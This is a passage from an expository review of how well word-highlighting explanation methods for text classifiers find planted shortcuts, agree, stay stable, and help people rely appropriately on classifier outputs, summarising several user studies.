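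Another of their experiments suggests the rankings are still useful. They deleted the lowest-scoring 90% of the tokens from long question-answering prompts for Qwen3-14B. The model still answered 56% of the questions correctly with AT2's scores, compared with 3.6% when all tokens had equal scores. When only 10% of the tokens were deleted, it answered 82% correctly.

The averages could still hide a few strong highlights in the irrelevant passage, which would mislead a reader much more than thousands of faint ones. In a published example, AT2 gave noticeable scores to punctuation and common words such as "the" in that passage. Measuring precision at the top of the ranking, as Bastings and colleagues did, would have shown directly how often the strongest highlights were wrong.

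ABO's large lead also needs some caution, because its scoring includes a penalty that pushes unnecessary scores towards zero. A measure that adds up every small score favours methods that do this.

For text classification, the bigger limit is that the password appears in only one sentence of the prompt, whereas a review's sentiment usually depends on many sentences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested retrieval. They also did not test removing whole sentences or paragraphs. That method might do very well here, because the model cannot know the password without the secret sentence, and deleting an unrelated sentence should rarely matter. The test therefore gives little reason to distrust paragraph-level highlights on a long document.

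### When there is nothing to find

The opposite kind of test gives the classifier nothing to learn. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset consisted only of full stops and commas. They reasoned that, since no position or token predicts the label, an unbiased explanation method should rank each one as most important equally often across many texts.

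They measured how far the actual choices were from this even spread, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1. Plain gradients usually had the strongest position bias (a preference for particular positions). For ModernBERT on full stops and commas, plain gradients had a position bias of 0.66, mostly towards the start of the text, while LIME's was 0.07. On average, ModernBERT's explanations had less position bias than BERT's on two of the three datasets and the same on the third, but more lexical bias (a preference for particular tokens) on all three. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method, so neither revealed these preferences.

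Plain gradients were the best method for BERT in the planted-shortcut test and one of the worst here. The two studies may have calculated scores from gradients differently, but their results are compatible, because a method might reliably find a strong cue when one exists and highlight the same positions by default when none does. A developer who sees the first word highlighted in text after text should therefore consider that the classifier may have found no clear signal.

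Some of the preferences may come from the classifiers rather than the explanation methods. The outputs of a network trained on random labels may depend more on the first token than on the tenth, in which case a method that keeps highlighting the first token describes the network correctly. Kamp and colleagues recognise that the model, the method and the random starting weights can all contribute to these preferences.

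They also tested a task with a real signal, deciding whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and was tested with its sentences in all six possible orders. Both classifiers scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. For BERT, the top-scoring word was somewhat more often in the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. ModernBERT's explanations had almost no position bias in those texts. If a classifier ignores position, the same sentence should be the most important in every order, but nobody checked whether BERT itself gives more weight to the last sentence.

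### What disagreement shows

Different methods often give different highlights for the same decision. In one film review that Bastings and colleagues show, gradient size gives the word "eastwood" the highest score in the text, LIME and gradient times input give it the lowest, and integrated gradients gives it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the classifier had learned to favour certain names could not tell from these scores whether it had.

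Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, argue that such disagreement means at least one method is unfaithful, because a trained model can have only one ranking of importance for a decision. This holds only if the methods are meant to measure the same thing. For the repeated prize offer, leave-one-out gives each copy a score of 0 and add-one-in gives each a score of 5. Both scores are correct because they measure the effects of different changes, deleting a copy and adding one.

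When two methods disagree, either at least one is inaccurate or they measure different things. If two programs both estimate Shapley values for the same output with the same removal operation, any difference between them means at least one is wrong. A gradient and a leave-one-out score can differ without either being wrong, because a tiny change to a word's vector and the loss of the whole word can have very different effects. A planted-shortcut test applies the same criterion to both methods by checking whether they rank the known tokens first.

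Some apparent disagreement also comes from how researchers measure it. Jukić and colleagues give the example of two methods that score the words of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Both give "great" by far the highest score, and the other six words get scores between 0.01 and 0.06, but in opposite orders. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.43, which suggests strong disagreement, while the ordinary correlation is 0.99. The ordinary correlation much better reflects what someone looking at the highlighted words would see.

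Even by ordinary correlation, four gradient-related methods agreed only weakly when explaining DistilBERT. The average correlation between two methods ranged from 0.28 to 0.36 across four datasets, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lower on texts that the classifier always got right during training than on texts where its predictions varied. Jukić and colleagues suspect that the easier texts contain plenty of evidence for the label, so small changes hardly affect the output and gradients carry little information.

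Changing how the classifier is trained can raise agreement between explanation methods. One technique keeps each token's internal vector close to the vector of the original word. On short film reviews, it raised DistilBERT's average correlation between methods from 0.28 to 0.60 with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the new training produces a different classifier, and closer agreement does not necessarily mean the explanations are more accurate.

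### Why agreement is not proof

Methods can agree because they share the same flaw. In the planted-shortcut test on BERT, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. For single tokens in short film reviews, both had a precision of 0.29, while gradient size had a precision of 0.99. A developer who compared these three methods and trusted the majority would usually have been wrong.

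Results from related methods also should not count as independent evidence. In Jukić and colleagues' LSTM, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP had a correlation of 1.00 on every dataset, so running the second added no evidence. Two removal methods that both use the mask token could similarly agree because the classifier responds oddly to masks.

Kamp and colleagues found that the method least like the others was usually also the most biased. For position bias, this was true for all six combinations of artificial dataset and model. They cautiously suggest that an outlier is more likely to be unreliable. But the result is partly due to how the measures are defined, because if most methods spread their choices fairly evenly, a method far from an even spread will also be far from the other methods. An outlier is worth checking more closely, but it can be right, as gradient size was on BERT.

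Jukić and colleagues accept that judging methods by agreement assumes most of them are close to the truth, which nobody can verify. They recommend using agreement only alongside other tests.

### Stability under small edits

An explanation can also change after a small edit to the text. If correcting a typo moves the main highlight to another word while the label stays the same, a reviewer will reasonably wonder what the highlight meant. Zhang and colleagues at the software company Workday, a different team from the one that hid the password, report that auditors raised this complaint about explanations in personnel and financial screening.

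The study used leave-one-out to score single words, and compared two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, with two sizes each of the language models Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. It applied six kinds of edit to 200 texts from each of three datasets. The table shows how often the top-scoring word changed after some of these edits.

| Edit | Encoders | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting random words | 83.4% | 19.8% |
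| Shuffling nearby words | 69.2% | 22.1% |
| Synonyms, or translation into German and back | about 3% | about 2% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from edits that damage the text. The deletions removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the words, so these edits were not always small. On average, the deletions would remove the top-scoring word in about 12% of cases, and the explanation should change when that happens.

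The formula in the paper also compares the position of the top word rather than the word itself. Deleting an early word moves all the later ones, so if the software follows the formula, an explanation that still picks the same later word counts as unstable. A model whose words often tie would mostly avoid this penalty, because ties go to the leftmost word. This account fits the low figure for translation less well, because translating a sentence into another language and back usually moves words too.

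Larger language models were more stable. The top word changed in about 15% of cases for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 8% for the largest. Zhang and colleagues also compared the five top-scoring words before and after each edit. The overlap, where 1 means identical sets, was 0.85 to 0.89 for the language models and about 0.6 for the encoders. They point out that every language model in the study was far larger than the encoders, so the study could not separate the effects of size and design.

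LIME was also unstable. In a smaller test on BERT, the top word changed in 74% of cases with LIME and 59% with leave-one-out. But as the researchers say, stability does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful. A program that always highlighted the first word would be stable under most edits but uninformative. An unstable explanation may also be accurate, if the edit changed which words the classifier depended on.

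### From planted words to real evidence

Tests with planted tokens give the clearest evidence that a method can find important tokens, but planted tokens are unusually easy to recognise. Those used by Bastings and colleagues had no other meaning and decided the label almost every time. In real text, the evidence is often spread over many words. A review might seem negative because of a dozen mildly disappointed phrases, none of which matters much alone, and a method that reliably finds one decisive token may rank those phrases badly. Jukić and colleagues add that planted tokens give no information about the relative importance of the rest of the text.

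Some shortcuts do not depend on particular words. A classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another may rely on how many words they share, and highlighting the shared words would not make that rule obvious. Bastings and colleagues limited their test to shortcuts that highlights could plausibly show.

The researchers also knew what they were looking for. Someone who sees "eastwood" highlighted in a real review has to decide whether it is a shortcut, reasonable evidence or noise. Precision on planted tokens does not measure how well people make that decision.

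A developer can make the test more relevant by planting a cue like the one they suspect the classifier relies on. To check whether highlights would reveal a reliance on ratings, they could add random ratings to some training reviews, set the labels to match, and try several methods on the resulting classifier. If a method misses these ratings even though they always determine the label, it is a poor choice for finding weaker cues in similar reviews. The developer has good reason to use a method that finds them to look for ratings, but much less reason to conclude that a classifier has no shortcuts because the method highlights nothing suspicious.

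## Whether highlights help people trust a classifier when they should

Even an accurate highlight does no good if the person looking at it misreads it or draws the wrong conclusion. Experiments with users measure four different things that people loosely call trust:

- Reported trust: what users say about the classifier, for example how strongly they agree that they trust it.
- Reliance: how often they accept its output.
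- Appropriate reliance: whether they accept the output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.
- Prediction: whether they can tell which label the classifier will give a text.

A user may report little trust in a classifier and still accept almost every label because checking takes too long, so a result on one measure of trust is weak evidence about the others.

### Why higher accuracy is not enough

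Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A user accepts 70% of its right outputs and 70% of its wrong ones. After the developer adds highlights, the user accepts 80% of both.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, out of 80 | 56 | 64 |
| Wrong outputs rejected, out of 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Correct final answers | 62 | 68 |

The user is no better than before at telling the classifier's right outputs from its wrong ones, and the classifier alone would have got 80 correct. A company could still report the six extra correct answers as proof that the highlights work.

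If the classifier is right with probability $q$, and the user accepts a share $a_R$ of its right outputs and $a_W$ of its wrong ones, the share of correct final answers is

$$q\,a_R + (1-q)(1-a_W)$$

If users accept right and wrong outputs at the same rate, their accuracy rises with that rate for any classifier that is right more than half the time. Appropriate reliance requires accepting right outputs more often than wrong ones. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 inputs. A user who accepted 90% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones would get 84 correct, 72 by accepting right outputs and 12 by rejecting wrong ones, which is four more than the classifier alone.

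In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) say a team of a person and a model has "complementary performance" when it is more accurate than either one alone. They found no instance of this in eight earlier studies where explanations had raised people's accuracy. In one of these studies, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time.

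Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by outcomes. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and a model 99.999% of the time. It is sensible for the person to accept the model's answer when unsure, but the usual definition counts this as inappropriate reliance if the answer turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate if the user accepts the model's answer whenever the model is expected to do better than they would. This is a fairer standard for a single decision. Over many decisions, the gap between how often users accept correct answers and how often they accept wrong ones is still informative, because it requires some ability to spot errors.

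### How people read the colours

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether the importance people infer from a highlight matches the importance it represents. They showed 50 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) 150 short review sentences with the words coloured in different strengths of red. For one word in each sentence, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been "to the model". The colours were random, so the model's behaviour could not explain any pattern in the ratings.

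Colour strength had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, as it should. But other things mattered too:

- Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight characters, then fell.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Words with strong positive or negative sentiment got higher ratings.
- A word got a lower rating if other words in its sentence had darker colours.
- Ratings crept upwards over the session.

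The effect of sentiment suggests that some people partly rated how important the word was to them. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they could not see why it would matter. A developer looking for an accidental cue needs to notice the kind of highlight that this participant discounted.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again in English with real scores from integrated gradients. Of these effects, only colour and word length appeared in all three studies, and the effect of sentiment did not reappear in that last study. The effect of word length is easy to avoid. Longer words have a larger coloured area, and when the researchers replaced the colours with bar charts, word length no longer affected the ratings.

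Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested whether the colour of one word, such as "New", changes how people read the colour of the next, such as "York". They used the same rating task with Wikipedia sentences, giving 64 people random colours and 36 people colours based on SHAP scores. With random colours, a word's rating moved towards the colour of the word on its left if the two formed a common phrase. If the neighbouring words were unrelated, the rating moved away from their colours.

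With SHAP scores, neighbouring words again had an effect, but within phrases the influence came from the word on the right. The results therefore show that neighbours matter, but they don't provide a reliable rule for correcting the colours. It is simpler to treat "New York" as one block with one score, so the phrase has no conflicting colours.

### Guessing what the classifier will do

If people learn from highlights how a classifier behaves, they should get better at guessing its label for a new text. A fair test has to remove the highlights before people guess. If evidence for "positive" is blue and evidence for "negative" is orange, people can guess the label from the colours without learning anything about the classifier. They could study highlighted examples, then guess the classifier's labels for plain texts or say which edits would change those labels.

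Better guesses about a classifier's output may not lead to better decisions, though. A user may know that a classifier will call a sarcastic review positive and still need to work out whether the review is positive. Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Bansal and colleagues, found that testing how well people guess a model's output can give misleading conclusions about which explanations improve decisions. Their study was about the fat content of food, so it is only indirect evidence about highlighted text.

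In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked participants to predict how likely the classifier was to be right, which is a cruder prediction. The classifier decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook, and the display highlighted the five words that contributed most to its decision. Participants reviewed three rounds of 15 passages, and the classifier was right on 80% of them in each round.

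Participants nevertheless thought it was improving. In an experiment with 144 crowdworkers, the average estimate of its accuracy rose with each round. In a second experiment, with 94 computer science students, the researchers varied the order of the rounds, and estimates still rose between the first round and the last.

Some participants only reviewed the outputs, some also corrected labels and rated the five words, and some chose better words themselves. The researchers told the last two groups that the classifier would learn from their feedback, although it never changed. The level of feedback did not significantly affect reported trust or estimated accuracy, but in an earlier experiment with images, people who corrected the boxes drawn around objects trusted the system less. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a box draws attention to a definite error, whereas choosing important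 words is partly a matter of opinion.

Every participant saw highlights, so the experiments cannot show whether highlights caused the rising estimates, only that they didn't prevent them. The highlights were probably faithful, because the classifier used naive Bayes. In this method each word contributes separately to the log-odds, so software can identify exactly the five words that contribute most.

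### An experiment with film-style reviews of beer and books

To test highlights directly, Bansal and colleagues trained RoBERTa classifiers on beer reviews and on book reviews, then picked 50 unambiguous reviews of each kind. The classifier was right on 42 of each 50, about as often as people were in a pilot study. This similar accuracy matters because it means users could gain from judging each label on its merits.

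Crowdworkers labelled all 50 reviews as positive or negative, learned after each one whether they were right, and earned bonuses for accuracy. Around 100 people took part in each of six conditions:

- No help.
- The classifier's label and its confidence.
- Label, confidence and LIME highlights for the predicted label.
- The same, with highlights for the opposite label as well.
- Highlights for the opposite label only when the classifier's confidence was below about 89%.
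- The same as the previous condition, but with phrases that one of the researchers had chosen by hand.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the classifier 84%. People who saw the classifier's label and confidence, but no explanation, were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Adding highlights for the predicted label gave 88%. No version with highlights was significantly better than the label and confidence alone, for beer or book reviews. Given the averages and the spread of the results, highlights for the predicted label are unlikely to have raised accuracy on beer reviews by more than one percentage point.

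People's overall accuracy can stay about the same even when their reliance on the classifier changes. The classifier was right on 42 reviews and wrong on 8, so a rise of about one point in people's accuracy on the 42 cancels a fall of five points on the 8. With beer reviews, highlights for the predicted label made people more accurate than confidence alone did when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled.

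Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations make people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it is correct. The book review results do not fit this well, because the same highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the classifier was wrong. That increase is less than half a review per person, so it may be noise, but either way it does not support the general claim. The researchers point out that most people could recognize the classifier's mistakes on those reviews themselves, and may have learned to ignore its recommendations.

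Showing evidence for both labels when confidence was low made people agree with the classifier less often in those cases, but it didn't improve their final accuracy. The classifier was right on 18 of the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence, so users who simply became more doubtful would reject more correct labels than wrong ones.

People liked the hand-picked phrases better than LIME's. For beer reviews, 53% rated the hand-picked explanations as useful, compared with 38% for LIME. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Some participants also said that highlights helped them skim the reviews. Saving time at the same accuracy would be useful, but the experiment was not designed to measure speed.

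### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two mistakes that people tend to group together as "overreliance". A user may follow the model too often, or follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. They consider only cases where the user's own answer differs from the model's, because when the answers match, nobody can tell which one the user followed.

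They compare four results. $R_\varnothing$ is the score from always following the model or always following one's own answer, whichever is better. $R$ is the score from making the best choice in each case. $R^m$ is the best score available to someone who follows the model exactly as often as the user does, and $B$ is the user's actual score. The two kinds of loss are then

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

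Suppose a person and a model disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the model is right in 70 of them. Always following the model gives 70 correct answers, and making the best choice in every case gives 100. One user follows the model in 70 cases picked at random, and another follows it in 90 cases picked at random.

| | Follows model in 70 cases | Follows model in 90 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 58 | 66 |
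| Best possible at that rate | 100 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 0.67 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.40 | 0.47 |

The first user follows the model exactly as often as an ideal user would, but gets fewer answers right than the second. Advising the first user to trust the model less would not help.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to another part of Bansal's study, in which people answered multiple-choice logic questions with written explanations. People followed the model somewhat more often than was ideal, but this caused very little loss. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and no type of explanation significantly reduced either kind of loss.

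The discrimination loss is large partly because the standard is demanding. In the main analysis, the ideal user in effect knows the right answer to each question, which no real person could. Guo and colleagues also tried a less well-informed ideal user and reported the same conclusions. They left out the beer and book reviews, saying that these had led to the same conclusions as the logic questions. But the books showed a different pattern when the classifier was wrong, so the new result may not hold for highlighted reviews.

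They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, which did use highlights. People who saw the model's label with highlights had about the same reliance loss as people who saw the label with a statement of the model's accuracy, but the second group had a smaller discrimination loss. This is a little surprising, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which reviews the model gets wrong. Perhaps it helped people decide when their own doubts were strong enough to overrule the model. The experiment is a poor test of complementary performance because the model was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would gain little by disagreeing with it.

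More recent work has not found a clear benefit either. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 24.6% when they worked alone to between 53.5% and 60.5% with four kinds of AI support, but adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's prediction made no significant difference. In every condition, people accepted correct predictions much more often than they recovered from incorrect ones.

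### Highlights drawn by people

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) compared highlights made by people with highlights made by software. The task was to answer questions about a passage, and the AI's answers were wrong half the time. The researchers collected 156 explanations from 40 people, including highlights of the words that supported an answer, then showed human and machine explanations to 136 other participants. The machine highlights came from integrated gradients and from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through a network's layers.

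Participants found the human highlights more helpful, but their performance did not differ significantly. They rated integrated gradients worst for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet those who saw integrated gradients had the highest scores. Participants who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with its explanations also generally did better.

The last result is partly due to the study's design, as Pafla and colleagues recognise. Half the answers were wrong, so anyone who tended to accept the AI's answers was bound to do badly. The same tendency would have led to far fewer mistakes with a classifier that is right 95% of the time. But the study is good evidence that ratings of helpfulness are a poor substitute for measuring decisions. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer can mislead the user, a problem Pafla and colleagues call the dilemma of AI errors.

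### Did faithfulness make a difference?

Highlights chosen by people, including the phrases that Bansal's team picked by hand, are plausible but would be faithful only by luck. Comparing them with highlights computed from the model might therefore seem to test whether faithful explanations help more. Neither study found a significant difference in people's performance between the two kinds of highlights.

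Faithfulness may still matter to users. Neither study established how faithful the machine highlights were, and the human highlights also differed from them in how sensible they looked. If the machine highlights were more faithful but less convincing, the effects of these two differences on users could have cancelled out.

Lai and Tan came closer to varying faithfulness itself, because one of their groups saw the model's label with a random heatmap. Guo and colleagues report how the groups ranked, from lowest to highest, on both accuracy and acceptance of the label:

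1. Label only
2. Label with random highlights
3. Label with similar examples
4. Label with real highlights
5. Label with the model's accuracy

Random highlights ranked above no highlights. They contain no information about the model, so any benefit must have come from making people more willing to accept its label. Because the model was much more accurate than the participants, accepting its label more often raises their accuracy by itself, as in the example of 62 and 68 correct answers. Real highlights ranked higher still, but that could be because they were faithful or because they marked words that looked like better reasons.

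None of these experiments separates the two explanations. Doing so would require pairs of highlights that people find equally convincing but that differ in how well they match a known shortcut. If users caught more errors with the more closely matching highlights, faithfulness would be the likely reason.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Guo and colleagues point out that an ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from an explanation, because it contains no information beyond what the text and the model's output already provide. Real people have limited time and patience, so explanations can still help by saving them work. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help mainly when they let people check whether the model's answer is right.

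Highlights can help a reader decide whether to trust an answer when the highlighted text is enough to verify it. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the model answers "Ulm", a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace confirms the answer. If a model labels a long film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer ended up disappointed. The highlights may faithfully show what the model relied on, but that evidence, though sensible, isn't enough to justify the label.

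A strange highlight may also lead a user to reject a correct label. A user who avoids this mistake still has to read the whole text, so the explanation saves no time.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, they judged that the explanation let people check the model's answer, and in all five the person and model together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without explanations. The five results that concern highlighted text are all among these 24.

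The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, and the results of the studies they classified were already public. The study by Pafla and colleagues also fits their account poorly. It used questions whose answers appear in the passage, so highlights should have helped, but human highlights did not significantly improve performance. The passages may have been short enough to check without highlights.

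Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the effect of making an AI's suggestions easier or harder to check. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw a highlighted path to that exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

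In the first study, 340 people solved mazes of three sizes. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, the highlighted path reduced overreliance, which is the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Following the path to check for walls is much easier than solving a maze that size. The highlighted path made no difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares.

Further studies found less overreliance when the explanation was easier to understand and when correct answers earned more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people accept wrong answers partly because checking them is not worth the effort. They also conclude that earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanations took about as much work as doing the task.

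Short reviews probably fall into that category. Participants took about 17 seconds to label a beer or book review, so highlights could save them little effort. A 50-page contract is more like the largest maze, but a highlight would help only if the passage it marked contained something that settled the question. Highlights on reviews don't settle it the way a path through a wall does in a maze.

Some classification tasks meet this condition. If a classifier labels a contract as containing an arbitration clause and highlights the clause, a lawyer can confirm the label by reading one paragraph. If the label is "no arbitration clause", no highlight can confirm it, and the lawyer has to search the document. Fok and Weld note the same asymmetry in mazes, where a proposed path that crosses a wall does not prove that no valid path exists.

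*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) supports the idea with a tool that extracts facts from documents. People who saw the relevant passages judged the tool's answers about as accurately as people who had the full text, and faster. Explanations written by a language model also saved time, but they made people less likely to notice errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar drawback in decisions about tutoring, where written reasoning led people to accept more of the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong.

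### Judging one label or finding a fault

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people deciding whether a particular output is right. A developer looking for faults in the classifier can compare hundreds of reviews before suspecting one, so a misleading highlight on a single review matters less. Developers also don't need the highlight to judge whether the label is correct, because they may already know.

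Faithfulness matters much more for judging the classifier than for checking a single decision. A lawyer who reads a highlighted arbitration clause can confirm the label even if the classifier relied on something else. In that case, a developer who trusts the same highlight would wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises such clauses. Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions for this reason, and accept that faithful explanations may well be useful for debugging.

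The evidence is mixed. Bansal and colleagues mention a medical model whose explanations, which described the whole model rather than one decision, helped experts notice that it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of death from pneumonia. They also cite research in which explanations led even data scientists to trust models too readily when deciding whether to deploy them.

In the textbook experiment, Honeycutt and colleagues had altered the classifier so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted as evidence for history. Highlights could have exposed this fault, since seeing "hardware" among the top words for a history label was a good clue. But in the experiment with students, participants rated the highlighted words as more relevant in the last round than in the first, even though the classifier had not changed. The researchers measured trust, estimated accuracy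 and the perceived relevance of the words, so their results do not show how many people worked out which three words were at fault.
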